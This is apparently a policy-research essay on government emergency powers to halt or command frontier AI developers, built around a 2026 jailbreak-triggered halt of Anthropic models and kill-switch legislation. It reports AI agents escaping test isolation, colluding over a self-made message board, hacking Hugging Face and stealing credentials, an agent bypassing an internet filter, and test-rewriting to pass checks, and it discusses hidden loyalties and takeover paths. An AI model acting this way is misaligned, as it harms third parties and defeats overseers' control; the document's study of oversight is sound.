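Administration officials told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the executive order. It is hard to see how, since officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary system and Anthropic had already let the government test Fable's safeguards before release. Their complaint makes more sense if they meant that a company asked to cooperate voluntarily should have withdrawn the model when officials called.

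### Other powers over frontier models

*The Law of Stop* notes that Congress has passed no law for stopping AI systems, although a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced in July. Without such a law, the government would have to adapt older powers. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo written before the Anthropic order, surveys these powers and concludes that they could not support a full licensing system. The table lists the most relevant powers.

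| Power | Possible use against a frontier model | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Demand information about the model; make the developer put government contracts first; allocate chips | Governments have mostly used it to increase production; the 2019 renewal ran only to September 2025 |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Prohibit dealings with foreigners that involve the model | Needs a declared emergency with a largely foreign source; exempts "informational materials" |
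| Communications Act, section 606(c) | Close or take control of computers and data centres | Needs a war or declared emergency; its wording concerns devices that emit radio waves and could aid navigation; no president had used it when the memo appeared |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Require safety tests | A developer can give up the contracts |

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government command of a developer. Its "priorities" power lets the government tell a company which orders to fill first. The memo suggests that officials could in theory use it to tell a developer to work on something other than a dangerous model, but calls this unprecedented and unlikely. The government used the priorities power during the COVID-19 pandemic to get more masks and ventilators made, but even then it did not use the Act's broader power to allocate materials and facilities.

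IEEPA has the same weakness as export controls, because it covers only foreign dealings. Its exemption for informational materials might also cover a model's answers. Legion LegalTech made a similar argument against the Commerce Department's order. After the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026, a president would have to expect judges to read the Act narrowly.

### Was the government right to act?

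David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a highly credible partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and reluctantly turned to export controls when the company refused. In a Politico report relayed by IAPP, an official said that officials had begged the company for hours. Another source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access, and that the company was "overly confident".

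This defence does not depend on Amazon's demonstration being dangerous in itself. Fable and Mythos are the same model, and only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself considered dangerous. If a simple request had got past them, officials could not know that Friday what a skilled attacker might get with a better one. They also had a reason to leave other companies alone, since one official said that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

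Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any jailbreak. It later found that every model it tested could produce the one working exploit, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The company also argued that nobody can yet make safeguards that resist every narrow jailbreak, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

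Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but independent experts supported parts of it. Moussouris said the researchers had asked what any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed out of line with the report. More than 120 cybersecurity and other technology professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

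thezvi proposes an experiment that would help settle the argument. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos can find and exploit a flaw that weaker models cannot. They would then try the "fix this code" method on Fable without knowing where the flaw was. If Fable did no better than the weaker models, the jailbreak had released nothing new. Anthropic says its review found that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but neither Amazon's report nor a test of this kind appears to be public.

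A halt of a few days was defensible given what officials knew that Friday. Anthropic could restore the model quickly if the officials turned out to be wrong, and officials could have used the time to have the claim tested. Even thezvi, who thinks the government's technical case was absurd, says Anthropic should have taken Fable down first and argued afterwards. Eighteen days is much harder to justify because Anthropic could show quite early that older models did the same things.

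Including Mythos 5 is even harder to justify as a response to Amazon's report, because only selected security partners had access to it, and the halt took that access away. Officials may have had another reason. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. According to reporting in The Verge, relayed by thezvi, the officials had confused this with a brief incident some weeks earlier.

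Some critics suspected that a grudge against Anthropic motivated the order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was still fighting the label in court in June. When the Commerce Department acted, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated and wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. The dispute may help explain why officials gave so little weight to Anthropic's assurances, but it does not show that they invented the danger. The quick settlement also suggests that they had a goal other than punishing the company.

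### Restoration and its price

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let a group of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It also restored access for the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. About 100 US institutions regained access, according to Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable became available worldwide again on 1 July.

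Sources give different lengths for the suspension because they count different things. The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June. The public was without Fable for 19 days, or 20 if 12 June and 1 July both count as full days. The first organisations to regain permission to use Mythos waited 14 days, and some of Anthropic's other partners were still waiting when the controls ended.

Anthropic worked closely with the government to train a new classifier so that Fable could return. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong. If older models can do everything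 the jailbreak allowed, the classifier hardly hindered attackers, though it did make programmers' work slightly harder.

Anthropic also made four commitments about the future:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with the tests.
- It will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
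- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic's account of the facts is right, the "fix this code" method would score low on at least the first measure. In June, the company and the government had no agreed scale to consult.

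### Halt or command?

The order followed the same sequence as the takeover of Banca Carige until the fourth step. Amazon's report was the threat. The declaration and the first order came in a single letter, as they had at Carige, though this letter was private. At the fourth step, Carige got new managers, but Anthropic kept its own. The company decided how to comply and built the repair, so the order of 12 June was a halt order. It was badly designed because it barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models they might have helped to fix, whereas the FAA had let Boeing fly its grounded aircraft for testing.

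The government came closer to command in the second letter, when it approved which organisations could use Mythos. The public record does not show who chose the organisations. If officials did, they were picking Anthropic's customers, but if Anthropic proposed the list and officials could only remove names, this was still a veto.

It is also unclear whether the four commitments were conditions for Fable's return. Anthropic presents them as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. Early access for testers is related to the original danger, but computing power for government research does nothing to stop anyone typing "fix this code". If officials demanded that computing power, they were using the halt to obtain something else. Lutnick's public explanation does not help much. He wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to make sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests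 (Fortune, 2026), but another developer could not test its own model against that standard.

The bodies that might have checked the Commerce Department were too slow. On 18 June the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a congressional letter asking what legal authority the department was relying on, whether it had followed the legally required public notice process, and what technical evaluation it had done. The government has still not disclosed much of this, including whether CAISI checked Amazon's claim before Lutnick signed the order. Maldonado criticises the settlement for leaving no published standard for the shutdown or the return. She argues that officials should have given Anthropic the details in confidence and a fixed time to repair the fault, and escalated only if that failed.

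### The delay of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI announced that it would release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. It had shown the government what the model could do, and the government had asked for the delay. OpenAI told officials who the partners were and called the arrangement a "short-term step", as Mayer Brown recounts. The general release followed around 9 July.

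No order required OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, so there was none for a court to review. Perez writes that OpenAI complied under protest, and that the government's influence rested on voluntary testing agreements that began in 2024. The delay did less damage than the sudden loss of Fable because nobody was relying on GPT-5.6 yet.

In the first days after Fable's shutdown, one person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not dare to defy the White House. An administration official said that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's delay is only one case, and the company may have had its own reasons for caution. It was legally free to refuse the government's request, but it had just seen the government issue an order against Anthropic after Anthropic refused one.

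## Whether fast AI incidents would bring the same shift

The June order was an easier case for officials than a loss of control would be. They knew which company to call, and they feared what attackers might do with the models, which were not yet doing any damage themselves. In a loss of control, an AI system could be causing harm while officials were still trying to find out who ran it. Earlier emergencies suggest that a public body is likely to move from constraint to command in such an incident if five conditions hold:

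- The harm outruns ordinary procedure.
- Officials distrust the operator.
- The overseer, or whoever displaces it, can get hold of the controls.
- Nobody has prepared a narrower order.
- Nobody else can end the emergency.

The first four make it likely that command will begin, and the fifth makes it likely to last.

As stated, the prediction could fit almost any outcome, so it needs a stricter definition of a shift. Suppose a shift counts only if, within 30 days of learning of the incident, a public body is directing the developer or the companies whose computers and networks its systems use, and is still doing so 90 days later. These cut-offs are arbitrary, but anyone can check whether an incident met them. If "likely" means at least an even chance, the probability of five incidents in a row meeting every condition without a shift would be at most about 3% (0.5⁵), so such a run would be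 a good reason to abandon the prediction. The prediction would also fail if governments took command just as often when the conditions were absent. Someone would have to score the conditions in the first few days, because once a government has taken over a company, it is easy to decide that officials must have distrusted it.

### Scoring the earlier cases

| Case | Harm outran procedure | Operator distrusted | Controls within reach | No narrower order ready | Nobody else could end it | Result |
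|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of Public Safety, 1793–94 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Command, over a year |
| Hawaii, 1941–44 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Command, nearly three years |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Command, 18 years so far |
| AIG, 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Command, about four years |
| Banca Carige, 2019 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Command, 13 months |
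| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Halt, 20 months |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Halt, 18 days |

The scores are judgements, and some could go the other way. For example, the French Convention gets a "partly" in the last column because its members were afraid to use their power to end the Committee's mandate. No case gets a clear yes on all five conditions. Carige gets only two, so an overseer can take command even when several conditions are missing.

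The conditions came from these cases, so a fair test of them needs new cases. Only the column on controls separates the five cases of command from the two halts, and that may be luck. Someone who looked at 50 unrelated features, each with an even chance of being present in any case, would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one that matched all seven results. The column is also close to circular, since the best evidence that officials could reach the controls is that they did.

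### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards for the tests and relied on other controls to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around those controls, compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An internal research model, comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, did most of this.

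The models were working as agents, carrying out tasks on their own with software tools. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 of them from one another. Perez cites an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, which found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they set up themselves. About 700 joined the attack. The investigators thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the program that scored their tests worked.

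The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited flaws in the software that processed it, and gained wider access, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). They then collected credentials and moved into several of Hugging Face's internal computer clusters. SecurityBrief UK reports that they worked from many short-lived computing environments and ran part of the operation through public services.

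Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the combined signals revealed the break-in. Its staff then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, and it did not know who had attacked it.

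OpenAI learned that it was responsible about four days later. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI investigated internally, then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) made its role public on 21 July.

This sequence exposes a gap in the first condition. An official cannot send an order to an operator until someone has identified the operator, so

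time to an order = time to detect + time to trace + time to decide

In June, tracing took no time, and the formal order reached Anthropic within a day of Amazon's first call. In the July case, even an official who could decide instantly would have had nobody to send an order to until about the 20th, a week after the attack had ended. A government can take command only if the harm moves too fast for ordinary procedure but lasts longer than this whole sequence.

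Two of the five conditions clearly held. The attack moved faster than ordinary procedure, and no federal law provided for halting an AI system. The other three did not clearly hold, since distrust of OpenAI grew only afterwards, the government had no access to the company's test systems, and Hugging Face was able to end the attack. The prediction is therefore that officials would not take over, and they didn't. This is weak support, because hardly any theory would predict that officials would take command after the attack was over.

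There was also more time to act than the speed of the attack might suggest. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. An inspector with access to the company's records would have had about two months to raise the alarm by ordinary means.

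### Pauses by the laboratories

The halts that followed came from AI companies themselves. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it explained that it had held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it reported halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

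OpenAI paused work again in September after an agent in training got around a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The company ended that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident of additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

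These pauses are evidence that a shift to command isn't inevitable, since officials have less reason to step in when an operator stops by itself. But they left nearly every decision to one company. Boeing had to satisfy regulators before the 737 MAX could return, whereas OpenAI decided when to stop, what to fix and when it would be confident enough to restart. OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July, which left out the weeks in which the behaviour had developed.

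Some people in the AI industry wanted outsiders to have a larger role. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement calling for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing to place independent evaluators inside the companies, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Perez points out that these proposals concern how fast companies develop new systems and don't specify who may stop a system that is already running.

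### The Super Intelligence Force

The government's main response was a new office, the Super Intelligence Force, named with President Trump's preferred term for AI. On 4 October Trump confirmed that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reports the appointment in the context of a series of incidents that began with Hugging Face. Congress had still not passed the AI Kill Switch Act.

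The force adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks to infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Its own recommendations are due within 120 days, by about 12 February 2027. Its charter directs it to look for ways to strengthen the federal response "under existing authorities" (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). The force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

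Its leaders nonetheless warned AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such reports, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that no act of Congress gave the plan a lasting basis.

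On 3 December officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House in September. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The Justice Department has set up its own task force to coordinate investigations and prosecutions involving AI and to act as its main contact with Clayton's office, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

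All of these measures constrain the companies, and much of that constraint depends on their consent. Five months after the Hugging Face incident, no public body was running an AI developer. The reporting system could still matter in a later emergency because it would shorten the time needed to detect and trace an incident, so officials would be more likely to hear of it while it was still going on.

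### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of AI incidents helps check how unusual the Hugging Face incident was. It starts from about 1,400 real-world incidents of harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each one, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents retained for analysis. In the other 240 or so, a company, a user, a court or somebody else stopped it.

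The study also found that, where a stop had been possible, cases of harm to information, the economy or society mostly lacked the legal authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or agents mostly lacked the technical means. A separate survey of 40 laws and other governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system could run again.

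The 80% figure is easy to misread. Some harms leave nothing to stop, such as a faked photograph that has already spread. Public accounts of an incident may leave out a stop, and a system that someone halted early may never cause enough harm for anyone to report it. Fixing the protocol in advance prevented Perez from adjusting the rules to suit the results, and using two models reduced the influence of either one's quirks. But language models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes, and even a human expert needs some guesswork to decide whether someone could have stopped a system.

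For the prediction about command, the study mainly sets an upper limit on how often governments took over. A government that took over an AI system would almost certainly stop or change what it was doing, so takeovers can account for at most about a fifth of these incidents, and probably far fewer. But most of the incidents were nothing like an emergency, so the rarity of takeovers is little guide to what would happen when all five conditions held. The finding about agents is more relevant, because an official with full legal authority still can't stop a system without the technical means to do so.

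### Why command could shift

A government that wanted control of the most capable models would have to deal with only the few companies that develop them. The June order ended access around the world with a single letter to one company. A technology spread among thousands of factories would be much harder to control.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives a more troubling reason, which is that a small group could rule without willing staff if AI systems could do the work of people such as soldiers, officials and technicians. Anyone who seizes power has always needed many of these people to cooperate, and they can refuse. In Seoul, for example, half-hearted soldiers helped to defeat martial law.

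The paper identifies three ways this could happen. Developers or officials might build AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader. Someone with access to the training process might give a system a secret loyalty that testers fail to find. Or a small group might get exclusive use of the most capable systems, which would give it better strategy, weapons and hacking than anyone else. The paper recommends audits for hidden loyalties, rules against building systems that would help with a coup, and access to strong AI for several institutions, so that no single office has an advantage.

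An emergency could give one part of a government exclusive access to a powerful AI model without anybody planning a coup. Suppose a government halts public use of a dangerous model but lets its own agencies keep using it to deal with the danger. Both decisions might be reasonable, but together they would give those agencies a capability that courts, legislators and rival companies lacked, and lifting the halt would end that advantage.

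A group can replace soldiers with AI systems only if those systems obey it, and a loss of control means that at least one system does not. OpenAI's agents in July, for example, would have been too unreliable for the job. The danger is greater if officials respond with a different, more reliable system, or if the misbehaviour is easy to correct once they control the model.

### Why it might not

Governments lack the skill to run frontier models, but an overseer can get around this by keeping some of the existing managers, as the ECB did at Carige. A government could likewise keep an AI company's engineers and give them new instructions. But the engineers could easily find work elsewhere, so this route to command depends on willing staff, whom Davidson and colleagues think AI might make unnecessary.

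A stronger objection is that AI systems are spread across many computers and countries. Taking over a developer achieves little if copies of its system are running on machines it does not own. Perez warns that stopping the activity in one place may not stop it elsewhere, and that a capable system may get around attempts to halt it. Other governments would also have to agree to act on their own territory.

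But if an AI system spread widely, a government could also be drawn into commanding many more companies. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes containing a system by cutting off what it needs to operate, including data centres, networks and electricity. An automatic circuit breaker may be enough when loss of control is accidental. For a system that is working against its human opponents, the paper sets out three classes of response. The mildest is to monitor more closely and isolate particular machines. The next is to shut down parts of networks and deny the system computing power. The most severe is to shut down power supplies, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. Someone would then have to decide which hospitals kept their electricity, so a government that had never run an AI company could end up running the grid.

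Gruetzemacher sets aside detection and most of verification, arguing that a response should work even when both are poor. The Hugging Face incident supports this for small measures, since the company stopped the attack without knowing its source. The argument is much less convincing for a national network shutdown. In terms of the earlier inequality, the harm from a mistaken order would be enormous, and a false alarm would be hard to distinguish from a real incident in the first few hours.

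A very fast incident may also end before any official acts. Automated defences then respond according to settings that a company chose months earlier. No public body takes command, but the overseer still cannot review the important decisions until afterwards.

These objections narrow the prediction but don't refute it. A government seems most likely to take over an AI developer when an incident lasts for weeks, runs mainly on the company's own machines, and comes after the company has refused to stop or been found to have concealed something. The July incident ran partly on the company's own machines but had neither of the other features.

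### What responders would need

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examined how well the US government could detect and handle three kinds of AI emergency. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses AI to speed up its own research tenfold. Several employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to tell. The paper recommends a hotline staffed by specialists, regular interviews with employees, auditors inside the companies, a federal response unit with a clear division of work between agencies, and plans with agreed triggers.

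A hotline would probably have done little in the spring of 2026, since staff who miss a warning sign have nothing to report. An auditor inside OpenAI might have noticed the signs. But an auditor who knows a company's systems well could also help a government run them, so placing auditors inside companies makes command more feasible as well as less necessary. Preparing a narrow halt doesn't have this drawback.

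Responders also need to agree on what they are responding to. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that definitions of loss of control differ on how severe an event must be and whether anyone can recover from it. They propose three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The Hugging Face incident looks like a deviation. Gruetzemacher's definition would exclude it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. Without a shared scale, officials could treat a small incident as a catastrophe, or dismiss a serious one after too many false alarms.

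Three US agencies published voluntary advice for developers on 16 October, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies advise developers to decide in advance when to shut agents down, including when monitoring fails. They also advise developers to preserve the model and its environment for investigators, and to check that monitors, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting anything. This advice helps operators shut agents down voluntarily, but it does not cover what officials should do if an operator refuses.

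Responders may find it hardest to decide when the emergency is over. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile AI system could leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and start again once containment ends. Suppose officials think there is a 50% chance that such a copy exists, and that a monthly search would find it 30% of the time. After six searches that find nothing, the chance that a copy exists is still about 10.5%. Getting it below 1% would take 13 months of searches that find nothing. Officials would have an honest reason to keep control all that time, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether they were using it as an excuse.

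Few countries have made even basic arrangements for AI incidents. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. The assessment may have missed secret plans, but these would be of little use to a foreign government or cloud company that had to act on them within hours.

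Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, and an accident that Perez describes supports their recommendation. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. For more than twenty minutes riders passed a marked stop button that any of them could have pressed, but nobody did. He died ten days later. An engineer on a night shift, deciding whether to halt an expensive training run because of an ambiguous alert, would have more reason to hesitate than those riders did.

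## Limits on who may issue an AI emergency order and what it may do

Any rider at the station near Boston could lawfully have pressed the stop button, but no American statute specifies who may stop a frontier model. This is partly why officials turned to export controls in June. Since then, members of Congress, California's government and Anthropic have each proposed an emergency power over AI models, and the European Union has started to enforce one it created in 2024. All four would let someone outside the company stop a dangerous model, but they differ on what has to happen first, who decides, and what else an order may require.

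### Four versions of the power

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill still in committee, would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or stop an AI system. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system the year before. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. By 19 October it had 12 cosponsors, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to introduce the bill again.

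California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. It recommends giving the state authority to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had vetoed a kill-switch requirement in 2024 but revived the idea in September (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The report is not binding. Legislators can propose bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promises to put "real shutdown authority into law" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

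Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises a draft bill that Anthropic has sent to members of Congress. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on 30 November Dario Amodei published a newer outline, which would let the government block models deemed unsafe.

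The European power is already law under the EU's AI Act of 2024, which sets rules for general-purpose models, those that can perform many different tasks. The European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | California report | Anthropic draft bill | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In a House committee | Recommendations to the legislature | Private draft | In force |
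| Trigger | An incident has occurred: 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended conduct, interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitors, or loss of control | Imminent catastrophic harm or a serious risk of losing control, if the developer cannot or will not act | A foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape | The Commission finds a measure "necessary and appropriate"; ordering mitigation of a systemic risk also takes a serious, substantiated concern |
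| Evidence | The secretary's own finding; company reports within 15 days | Findings from independent evaluators; company reports within 48 hours, or 24 if catastrophe is imminent | Reports from registered evaluators within 72 hours | Company documents, the Commission's own tests, alerts from a scientific panel |
| Who orders | The secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials | State officials | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request | The European Commission |
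| Permitted acts | "Action", which may include stopping the system or cutting off users | Halting the model | Blocking release or use | Requiring compliance or mitigation; restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model |
| Least restrictive measure | Not required, but the action must be proportionate | Required | Left to the judge, under the usual limits on injunctions | Required by the EU's general principle of proportionality |
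| Court review | Afterwards; the order stays in force | Afterwards; the developer may seek a temporary injunction | Before the order | Afterwards; a court may suspend the order |
| Penalties | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order | For the legislature to set | Contempt of court | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could make California's power less effective. As Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Even if California could still order a shutdown, it might lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to order one. Trahan now proposes to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, but Obernolte has not yet agreed, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy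 Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer announced another plan on 19 November, but have so far released only an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for safety legislation but says the scope and timing of any new law are uncertain.

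### What should count as an emergency

Lieu and Moran presented their bill as an answer to the Hugging Face attack and the government's June order. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) says the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents". Probably neither incident would have met the bill's trigger.

Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they broke into Hugging Face. The bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached another company's servers. OpenAI could answer that "other structured testing" carries no such condition. It could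 also argue that the bill applies to companies that offer their systems to others, and that it had not released the model that did most of the damage. This second argument is weaker because OpenAI sells many other models.

The June case fits even less well. The jailbreak came from Amazon researchers, who may have been running a structured test, and nobody had been hurt. Fable had also done what its users asked, so it is hard to say that it was pursuing a goal its developer had not intended. The secretary must also find that an incident "has occurred", so he could not issue an order to prevent a disaster he expected the next day.

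In other ways the trigger is too easy to meet. The bill defines loss of control as a system's pursuit of a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, even if no harm results. A coding assistant that rewrites a test so that its own faulty program passes might qualify. This behaviour is so common that a secretary could find a covered incident at almost any large developer in almost any month. The order would still have to be proportionate, but the trigger would not limit when the secretary could issue one.

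Excluding testing makes sense because developers provoke bad behaviour in tests so that they can correct it, and they would test less if each alarming result could shut down their product. But the exclusion could depend on where the effects occur instead of why the system was running. It would then cover only effects that stay on computers, accounts and networks the tester has permission to use. Under that rule, the Hugging Face attack would qualify for an emergency order. So would the September incident in which an agent sent questions to an outside chatbot, although pausing that one training run would have been enough.

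The trigger should also depend on acts that leave a record, because nobody can observe an AI system's goal directly. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to infer a goal from tens of thousands of messages. Investigators can much more easily establish that a system used stolen credentials, copied its own weights or kept running after an instruction to stop.

### Who establishes the facts

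A trigger this specific still needs someone to check whether it has been met. In June, the government relied on Amazon's report, perhaps without checking it. A developer is no better placed to judge, because it loses money if the trigger has been met. Under the proposal in California's report, state-licensed private bodies called independent verification organisations would do the checking. They would need enough access to test the models and would have to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

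Independence is hard to keep when the companies choose and pay their auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories. The report suggests that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors instead, and proposes letting the state revoke the licence of any auditor that is no longer independent. These measures would protect auditors from the companies but make them depend on the state, which also wants to issue the orders. Fixed terms for auditors or assigning evaluations by lot would reduce that dependence.

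Requiring a second opinion makes mistaken orders rarer but missed emergencies more common. Suppose officials receive 20 alarming reports in a year, one of them about a real emergency. An evaluator who takes a first look flags 90% of real emergencies and 10% of false alarms. Orders based on that look alone would on average stop 0.9 real emergencies and 1.9 systems that posed no emergency, so about two-thirds of the orders would be mistakes. Now suppose a second team must agree, and it confirms 90% of the real emergencies and 20% of the false alarms that reach it. Fewer than a third of the orders would then be mistakes (0.38 out of 1.19), but the chance of missing the real emergency would rise from 10% to 19%.

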